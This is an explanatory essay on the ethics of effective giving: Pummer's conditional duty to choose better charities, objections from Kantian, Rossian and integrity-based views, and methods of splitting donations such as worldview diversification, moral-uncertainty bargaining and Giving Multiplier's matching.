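Pummer's later book *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) goes beyond the conditional duty. *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, by Sinclair, sets out the book's argument and objects to it. Pummer distinguishes requiring reasons, which tend to make an act a duty, from permitting reasons, which can excuse a person from it. A stranger's life gives a requiring reason, and the rescuer's sacrifice gives a permitting reason. He imagines a hiker who sees an emergency marked on her phone and can pay to move a bulldozer into the path of a boulder. He argues that it makes no difference whether the person in danger is ten feet or a thousand miles away. He concludes that many of us must spend at least a tenth of our time and money helping others, and that people who spend exactly a tenth must spend it as cost-effectively as they can.

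Sinclair agrees that distance in itself doesn't matter, but he thinks that in these cases, unlike in much of ordinary life, someone has taken in that a particular person is about to die. If the hiker does nothing, we can presume that she places too little value on that person's life. In a contrasting case, a cyclist rides past a school every day and has warned the authorities for years that a child will one day slip through its broken gate. One morning a child does, and drowns in the river beside the path while the cyclist rides by without noticing. He hasn't wronged the child in the way that someone who watched and did nothing would have. Sinclair thinks that people who know about global poverty are usually more like the cyclist, because they know that children will die but not which ones.

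One could reply that failing to notice can itself be a wrong, as when a parent never checks on a child in the bath. Sinclair accepts this about parents, since everyone expects them to watch their children. But he says Pummer would need a theory of what we are responsible for noticing to extend the point to strangers, and the cases don't include one.

This objection is serious against a duty to give a tenth of one's income, but weaker against the conditional duty. Someone comparing two malaria charities is already thinking about the children. If she reads that one charity protects a hundred times as many as the other and chooses the less effective one for no reason, she can't say she didn't notice. Her choice may not express contempt for any particular child, but Sinclair leaves open that it could be wrong in some other way.

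### When switching would cost the giver something

Most donors would dispute Pummer's third step. He uses "cost" broadly, to include losses to a person's projects, relationships and personal concerns as well as her wellbeing. A donor who cares about blindness loses something if she has to give to another cause, even if she is no poorer for it. Pummer thinks the same considerations that allow people to keep their money can sometimes allow them to choose where it goes. He therefore accepts that she may support a blindness charity that does slightly less good than one working on something else.

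A man whose sister died of motor neurone disease might give $2,000 a year to research on it. Two funds support this research, and one achieves five times as much as the other with the same money. He has no attachment to either fund, so he would lose nothing by switching to the better one, and Pummer's original principle applies. A malaria charity would do more good than either fund, but giving to it instead would mean abandoning a cause he cares about.

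McMahan thinks this may settle the matter in the donor's favour. Giving $2,000 to the research is already more than morality requires of him. If he gave it to the malaria charity instead, he would part with the same money and also give up his hope of helping to defeat the disease being researched. It would be strange if deciding to be generous created a duty to sacrifice even more.

Pummer replies by changing Arm Donor slightly. The bystander can save the one by losing her arm, or save the hundred by losing her arm and getting a mild sore throat. Saving the hundred requires a greater sacrifice than she has to make for anyone, so by McMahan's reasoning she may save the one. Yet saving the one still seems wrong. The total sacrifice explains why she may do nothing, but only the extra sacrifice could justify saving the one instead of the hundred, and a sore throat is a poor reason for letting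 ninety-nine more people die.

This argument shows that donors can't justify every choice by pointing out that they didn't have to give. Pummer proposes stronger versions of his principle, on which it is wrong to do something much worse even if the better act would require a slightly, moderately or much greater sacrifice from the agent. He finds the "slightly" version plausible, and suspects that the "moderately" version is also true when the loss is only to a person's projects. He admits that the principle becomes less plausible as it gets stronger. He also suggests exceptions for people who are very badly off or have already sacrificed a great deal for others.

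Whether the brother may give to the research therefore depends on how much it means to him. If he would be only a little disappointed to give it up, the gift is wrong under Pummer's stronger principles. If he has spent years raising money for the cause, writing to other families and visiting the laboratory, the loss is much larger, and the gift may not be wrong under those principles. Pummer also mentions, without endorsing it, the idea that having a friend killed by a drunk driver might itself give someone a reason to campaign against drunk driving, regardless of what she wants or cares about. If bereavement creates such reasons, the brother could appeal to his sister's death even if his feelings had faded.

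### Integrity and the giver's projects

Williams's best-known objection to utilitarianism, from 1973, concerns a chemist called George, who needs a job but opposes chemical and biological weapons. If he turns down a post at a weapons laboratory, a more enthusiastic rival will take it and do more harm. Utilitarians seem to require George to accept. Williams argued that this requirement attacks George's integrity, because it treats his deepest commitments as preferences he must give up whenever doing so would produce a better outcome.

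The conditional duty doesn't require anything like this of George. He can refuse the job and spend his time and money on the things he cares about. The duty leaves almost every non-charitable project unaffected.

That creates a different problem, because the duty seems to restrict people most when their projects are generous. Suppose one woman lives for sailing and another for the hospice where she has volunteered for twenty years. The first is allowed to spend $1,000 on a new sail. If the second is not allowed to spend $1,000 on the hospice, she has less freedom than the sailor to live by her own commitments, merely because hers benefit someone else.

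Pummer can avoid this result because he counts the loss of a project as a cost. If sailing matters enough to the first woman to justify the sail, and the hospice matters as much to the second, giving up the hospice would be just as great a loss. But this reply only works for commitments that are central to someone's life. A person can't claim her integrity is at stake whenever she prefers one charity to another, just as she couldn't refuse to pull a child from a pond because she was on her way to a boat show.

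The reply also limits how far donors can appeal to integrity. Evelyn, who wrote a cheque after seeing a flyer, would lose nothing she cares about by sending it elsewhere. Helmsley is a harder case because, as McMahan accepts, she cared about dogs and would have lost something by giving up her gift to them. But he doubts that a passion for animals is an adequate reason to save an animal instead of a person when the rescuer can do either at no risk. He also denies that she was morally entitled to most of her fortune. In his view, she had to give that part away, and her wishes about it didn't count.

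### Kant's latitude

Immanuel Kant called beneficence an imperfect duty, which means that a person must adopt other people's happiness as an end but has some latitude in how, when and how far she pursues it. Under a perfect duty, such as the duty not to make a false promise, exactly what she must do or avoid is fixed. Many donors would cite this latitude against Pummer. If the woman adopts the happiness of others as an end and acts on it by supporting the hospice, she seems to have done what Kant asks, and nobody can complain that she should have helped someone else.

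The strength of this objection depends on what the latitude is for. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that a wide duty permits people to limit one duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbours in general, but not to make exceptions as they please. He also thinks people can wish everyone well equally and still do much more for those closer to them. On this view, the woman may act on her gratitude to the nurses, but she may not pick the weaker of two malaria charities on a whim, since no other duty or attachment counts against choosing the better one.

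A follower of Kant has a further reason to avoid waste. Kant held that anyone who wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, so far as reason guides her. If a donor says her end is to restore sight to blind people, but knowingly gives to a charity that cures one person instead of a hundred, it is fair to ask whether she has really adopted that end. This argument applies only to how she pursues the end she has chosen. If her end is to help the dying in her town, she can pursue it rationally and efficiently without considering malaria.

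Imperfect duties and Pummer's principle conflict less than they seem to. Both leave a donor free to decide how much to give, within limits, and both count against careless giving within a cause. They conflict over donors with a modest attachment to a cause. Someone who slightly prefers cancer research to malaria prevention acts wrongly according to Pummer if the difference in good is large enough, while Herman and other Kantians may regard her preference as a perfectly good way of making the duty her own.

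### Ross's route

W. D. Ross gives people who reject utilitarianism a more direct argument. In *The Right and the Good* (1930) he lists several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, avoiding harm and doing good to others. Each gives a pro tanto reason, which a weightier duty can override. He bases the duty to do good simply on the fact that there are other beings whose condition we can improve. Ross thinks that when no special obligation applies, we ought to do whatever produces the most good.

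Special obligations make Ross's view very different from utilitarianism. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one man would give that man 1,000 units of good, and that breaking it would give another man 1,001. A utilitarian must break the promise, but Ross thinks only a much greater difference would justify breaking it. Gratitude works the same way, so if the woman owes something to the nurses, she shouldn't abandon them for a slightly larger benefit elsewhere. She would have difficulty using Ross to defend the whole $1,000, however, because the 3,000-fold gap between night nursing and malaria prevention surely counts as a much greater difference.

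Ross's theory also seems to require more giving than most donors would like, because it includes no general permission to put one's own comfort first. If the woman has no special obligation to spend her next $1,000 on anything in particular, and a child at risk of malaria would benefit from it more than she would, she seems obliged to give that too. Someone who wants giving to remain optional has to add such a permission, and then needs an argument like Pummer's to show that it doesn't extend to the choice of charity.

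MacAskill and Pummer rely on a more modest view that they believe is "portable" between moral theories. On this view, other things being equal, we have some reason to benefit anyone, more reason to benefit people more, and most reason to benefit them as much as possible. They find versions of it in Ross, in virtue ethics and in contractualism, the theory that acts are wrong if they break rules nobody could reasonably reject. But having a reason to do something doesn't always make it a duty, and they leave open when it does. A virtue ethicist who followed Crary could also deny that benefits to different people add up to a total that anyone has most reason to promote.

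### How much of the duty survives

Berg (2023) observes that effective altruists have long had a clear, non-arbitrary standard for where people ought to give. The conditional duty is much looser, since it doesn't require anyone to find the single best charity or to care about a difference of a few per cent. It is strongest when a donor could do much more good with the same money, has good evidence of this, owes nobody the gift and would lose nothing she cares about by switching. In such a case, or if she would lose only a little, it is wrong to give to the worse charity, and a person can accept this without accepting utilitarianism. The duty weakens as the loss grows, and if the gift expresses one of the main commitments of her life, the argument no longer shows that she does anything wrong.

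For the woman with $1,000, this means that neither a vague preference for something local nor a passing wish to see her father's name on the hospice wall would be enough. If she has made the care of the dying a large part of her life since he died, she may give to the hospice, though she should still ask whether another hospice would do far more with the money and whether she would mind supporting that one instead. Pummer adds that a donor can often divide her gift, and that the sacrifice involved in giving nothing to a favourite cause may be large enough to justify giving it some of the money but not all.

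Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, thinks that conditional duties apply to only a narrow range of donors, and that effective altruists can't base their main claims on them. He is probably right about choices between causes, because so many people give to a cause for personal reasons. The duties apply to more donors when the choice is between charities within a cause. The study that Schambra cites found that few American donors compare how charities perform. Many of those who don't could presumably have found a better charity for the same disease or kind of need.

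Berkey concludes that effective altruists have to defend a fairly demanding duty to give. McMahan, who supports effective altruism, also suggests that they might do better to argue that more giving is obligatory than people suppose. If a well-off person owes a tenth of her income to people in severe need, as Pummer claims in his later book, she can't fulfil that duty by pursuing a project of her own, however much it means to her. She would be free to favour the hospice only with what she gave beyond that tenth.

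## Dividing one's giving between several values

A donor can give a tenth of her income where it does the most good and support the hospice with other money, so she does not have to choose one value over the other. Some philanthropists already divide billions of dollars this way. But donors who split their giving still have to decide how much each value gets, and people who recommend splitting disagree about how to decide this and about why anyone should split at all.

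### Two budgets

The simplest method is to keep one budget for the impartial good and another for causes close to the giver, fix the size of each in advance, and then look for the best use of the money within each. People who take Giving What We Can's 10 per cent pledge already have the impartial budget. The organisation's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that its roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record over $80 million in donations a year. If the woman earns $50,000 and takes the pledge, she sets aside $5,000 for effective charities and can give $1,000 to the hospice out of the other $45,000.

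With two budgets, she doesn't have to compare night nursing with malaria nets, but she still needs a way to decide how large each budget should be. A man who gives $50 to a malaria charity and $5,000 to his old school also has two budgets. The $1,000 would have bought the same number of nets whichever budget it came from, so the division makes no difference to a child at risk of malaria. The woman still needs a reason to think she may spend the second budget as she likes, such as Pummer's view that giving up an important project can be too great a sacrifice to require.

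### Four worldviews

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, divides its money between "worldviews". A worldview combines assumptions about what matters morally, how change happens and what counts as good evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four:

- **Global Health and Wellbeing:** measurable gains in wellbeing, often for some of the world's poorest people.
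- **Global Catastrophic Risk:** preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress:** improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
- **Animal-Inclusive:** moral concern for animals as well as humans.

Open Philanthropy generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, but it has no precise formula. In 2018 it expected interested staff to write down the allocations they preferred and discuss their differences, after which the funders would make the final decision.

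If a funder instead measures every grant on one scale and funds the best, the choice can depend on the unit of measurement. Open Philanthropy illustrated this with an example about chickens. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that improving a chicken's life matters 1 per cent as much as improving a human's, and a 50 per cent chance that it doesn't matter at all. If she measures in human lives, a chicken counts for 0.5 per cent of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. If she measures in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on the first view and an astronomical number, say a billion, on the second. The average is about 500 million, so on the same beliefs, helping the 1,000 people is now better.

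Coefficient Giving considers this kind of incommensurability (the lack of any shared scale) the most compelling reason to split, though it admits that the idea is controversial. Another reason, diminishing returns, would apply even if a shared scale existed. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky estimated that for some causes, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose a funder has $100 million and ten worldviews, one of which offers opportunities five times as good as the others. If $10 million does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview, it does 5 in the best one, and the whole $100 million does 10 there. Spreading the money evenly does 14 units of good, 5 in the best worldview and 1 in each of the other nine.

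On these figures, though, giving everything to the best worldview is better than splitting the money once that worldview is more than nine times as good as the rest. Preventing malaria deaths scored about 3,000 times as much as night nursing, so diminishing returns would never justify giving the hospice a share.

Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with far more money will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would achieve perhaps half as much by her own standards, but each person would do far better whenever someone else was rich. A community-minded donor could join such an agreement, so this argument could in principle support giving to the hospice, unlike the argument from diminishing returns.

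In practice the funder uses more than one approach. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving describes having tried to equalise what an extra dollar achieves within causes and "sometimes across" them, which requires some common measure. Shares can also change quickly. Coefficient Giving first committed $175 million for 2026 to GiveWell's recommendations, then raised the amount to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It calls the increase a one-off surge, so the change can hardly mean that it now finds the case for global health more than five times as credible.

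### Credences, votes and bargains

A person may also split her giving because she doesn't know which moral view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine Jane, who is torn between a theory on which she should pay for deworming pills for distant children and one on which she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should divide her fortune in proportion to her credence in each theory, meaning how confident she is that it is true.

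Suppose the woman with $1,000 has 60 per cent credence in an impartial view, 30 per cent in a view that puts the worst off first, and 10 per cent in a view that puts her community first. The impartial view favours malaria nets, the need-first view a clinic for refugees in desperate condition, and the community-first view the hospice. The table gives invented scores for the value of a $100 gift under each view, and averages them using her credences as weights.

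| Gift of $100 | Impartial (60%) | Need-first (30%) | Community-first (10%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Refugee clinic | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Hospice | 0 | 3 | 10 | 1.9 |

Different rules turn the same credences into very different gifts.

| Rule | Nets | Refugee clinic | Hospice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional splitting | $600 | $300 | $100 |
| Majority choice | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
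| Highest weighted average | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Highest weighted average, if the community-first view scores the hospice at 100 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

Under majority choice, the community-first view gets nothing in any year as long as her credences stay the same. The rule has a further problem if she applies it to theories instead of charities. She might divide her 60 per cent credence in the impartial view equally between its utilitarian, prioritarian and egalitarian versions. Each version then has 20 per cent, and the need-first view becomes her favourite theory at 30 per cent. She therefore gives everything to the clinic, although she is still 60 per cent confident that nets are the better choice.

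Maximising the weighted average is the moral version of maximising expected value. It takes account of how much is at stake on each view, but it almost never leads to a split, because every dollar goes to the option with the highest average. It also assumes that a 10 on one view means the same as a 10 on another. If the hospice scored above 68 on the community-first view instead of 10, a view she thinks is probably false would determine where the whole gift went, a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

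In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "moral parliament", in which each view has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The woman's parliament would have 60 impartial delegates, 30 need-first delegates and 10 community-first delegates. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a minority.

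Suppose the delegates can also choose a charity that supplies nets in the poorest and most dangerous districts. Per $100, it scores 9 on the impartial view, 8 on the need-first view and 2 on the community-first view. Impartial and need-first delegates prefer this charity to a lottery between nets and the clinic, so it gets 90 votes and receives the whole $1,000. The community-first delegates can bargain, but they have too little to offer.

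Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a marketplace. Each view has a representative who owns a share of the money and agrees to a deal only if it improves on spending that share alone. The impartial and need-first representatives would pool their $900 in the compromise charity, and the last $100 would still go to the hospice. Such deals can also prevent waste. In one of their cases, Jane is torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one on which creating people is wrong. If she divides her money between fertility treatment and contraception, the two gifts cancel out. Both representatives would rather buy malaria nets than achieve nothing, so they agree to buy the nets.

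The marketplace is the best of these methods for someone who wants minority views to have some influence. But the community-first view is protected because it starts with $100, and someone who thinks stakes should matter as well as confidence may see no reason to accept that starting point.

### What donors do when they can split

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) tested whether ordinary donors like to split their donations. In their first study, 895 Americans named their favourite charity and read about a deworming charity that experts considered about 100 times as effective as typical charities. Each person could keep $100 or give away any part of it, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision.

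When participants had to choose one charity, 82.3 per cent chose their favourite and 17.7 per cent chose the deworming charity. When another group could also divide the gift equally, 51.6 per cent did so, 45.6 per cent gave only to their favourite and 2.7 per cent gave only to deworming. The option to split apparently drew people away from giving everything to either charity, but the average amount going to deworming rose 76 per cent, from $8.23 to $14.51. Total giving did not change significantly.

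Further studies examined why people split their donations. When participants could pair their favourite charity with one of three others, 56 per cent chose the one that the researchers had described as highly effective. The other two, one described as popular and one given no special description, got 21 and 22 per cent. In another study, people who chose an equal split felt that it supported a personally meaningful cause almost as well as giving everything to their favourite. They seem to get most of the satisfaction from the first half of the gift, which leaves the second half free for another purpose.

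In a study of 421 people, researchers offered to add money to one group's donations. The offer was 5 per cent for giving only to a favourite charity, 25 per cent for splitting the donation equally between the favourite and an effective charity, and 50 per cent for giving only to the effective charity. Donations to the effective charity averaged $27.47 in this group and $17.77 in a control group without the offer. The matching money cost $3.73 per person, so each dollar of it brought in about $2.60 extra for the effective charity.

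These results may not hold everywhere. Among Indian participants, 42.1 per cent chose the effective charity even when they couldn't split their donations, and letting them split did not increase the amount that charity received.

Caviola and Greene applied the method on a website, Giving Multiplier, which opened to the public in November 2020. According to the EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier*, the website adds 9 to 90 per cent to a donation if at least a tenth goes to an effective charity on its list. Some donors fund these additions by giving the share meant for an effective charity to the matching fund instead. In the first 14 months, among donors who agreed to share their data, 65 per cent of the money went to effective charities that they said they would not otherwise have supported. This figure relies on donors' own reports, and the website has no control group.

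The idea has lasted. By June 2026, Giving Multiplier had processed $6.07 million from 15,322 donations, of which $3.87 million (64 per cent) went to effective charities. Annual donations fell from $1.2 million in 2021 to about $640,000 in 2023, then rose to $1.8 million in 2025. The 2025 total was still tiny beside Coefficient Giving's budget, which exceeded $1 billion that year.

Caviola and Greene's studies show that many people are happy to split their giving, but not whether splitting is right. Caviola and Greene also do not argue that effective giving is good, because they consider that a value judgement beyond the scope of their paper.

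### What a split costs

By GiveWell's average figures, $1,000 spent on nets saves 0.18 of a life. If the woman splits her money 60–30–10, the $600 she spends on nets saves 0.11 of a life. The refugee clinic and the hospice also do some good, but on the impartial view that good doesn't make up the difference. Someone who is certain of that view should therefore not split a gift this small.

Someone who is uncertain can reply that this measures the loss only by a view she partly doubts. Coefficient Giving accepts that its approach will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". Its advice to small donors is harder to defend. Karnofsky thought that splitting made no sense for an individual giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, and Coefficient Giving still thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area. That follows if the reason for splitting is diminishing returns, because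 $1,000 won't use up the best opportunities to supply nets. But if the reason is incommensurability, meaning that no common scale can rank the worldviews, it applies to the woman as much as to a billionaire.

The size of the loss also depends on what a donor would otherwise do. Splitting saves fewer lives than giving everything to nets, but more than giving everything to the hospice. Effective altruists can therefore recommend splitting to people like Caviola and Greene's participants without believing that anyone has a good moral reason to split.

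### A taste or a reason

People who care about community may find that recommendation patronising. In Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent*, Caviola speaks of charities that are "close to our hearts", and *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* describes a strategy of working with people's preferences instead of trying to displace them. This is a reasonable way for psychologists to study what motivates donors, but a member of a mutual aid network may think she has a *reason* to support it, whether or not doing so feels meaningful. Similarly, if she owed a neighbour $100, paying $50 wouldn't settle the debt, even if it gave her most of the satisfaction of repaying it all.

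People who keep two budgets can avoid this objection if they use the second for duties and commitments as well as pleasures. But they must let the duties determine its size. If they fix the second budget first and fit their duties into whatever is left, they are treating a debt to the nurses as optional spending, like a restaurant meal.

A giver who splits her money by credence takes community more seriously, because she treats the community-first view as a possible moral truth and gives it a share. But the size of that share depends on how confident she is in the view, not on how much she owes. If fairness to the other families requires the woman to give the hospice $150, she will still give it only $100 because her credence is 10 per cent. And if she became certain that she owed $150, that would be no reason to give the hospice the whole $1,000.

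Pluralists have a more basic problem with the method. A follower of Ross may be certain that both gratitude and doing good give her reasons. She isn't uncertain between two theories, so she has no credences to divide her money by. She has to judge how strong each reason is in this case, and she may conclude that she should split her money or give it all to one side.

### Which views get a share

A critic of effective altruism might suspect that Coefficient Giving divides its money only between views that are already impartial and welfarist. Its own account largely confirms that they are impartial. Its four worldviews differ over whether animals count, how far ahead to look, what evidence to trust and how change happens, but none gives priority to the donor's family, town or country. Coefficient Giving does mention a worldview that "prizes present-day reciprocity and shared social bonds",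 but only as an example of one that is hard to compare with others. It says its four worldviews are not exhaustive, and working on varied causes helps people see its "consistent concern for helping others as much as possible".

Coefficient Giving's grants fit this description, covering air quality, pandemics, farm animals and economic growth, among other things. It has also paid for campaigns to build more housing in New York and California, which help people much closer to home than malaria nets do. It counts these campaigns among its successes because they will allow hundreds of thousands of new homes, not because it owes anything to residents of those states.

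The suspicion about welfarism is harder to confirm. Coefficient Giving asks how to weigh longer lives and higher incomes against an "expansion of rights", and it doesn't say that scientific progress matters only for wellbeing. The 2018 version also left some room for views that are not consequentialist, such as putting humans before animals because of special obligations to humans. It also included a plan to reserve about 10 per cent for "straightforward charity", partly because Karnofsky wanted to be ethical by several standards, "not all of which are consequentialist". But that money was to follow GiveWell's recommendations, so it too would go to an impartial cause.

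The split is therefore much narrower than Gabriel's proposal to fit advice to each donor's values, and closer to what Berg calls a medium tent. It can settle disagreements between people who want to help others impartially but can't agree on whom to help or how. It doesn't settle the woman's disagreement with effective altruists, because none of the values included in the split gives priority to her town.

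Adding a community-first worldview would not be simple, because reasons to favour a community depend on who is giving. Coefficient Giving advises many donors, who live in different places and have different people to thank. A single budget for "community" would have to favour one donor's home over another's or treat all communities alike, which would make it impartial again. Donors who want to support their own communities would each have to set that money aside themselves.
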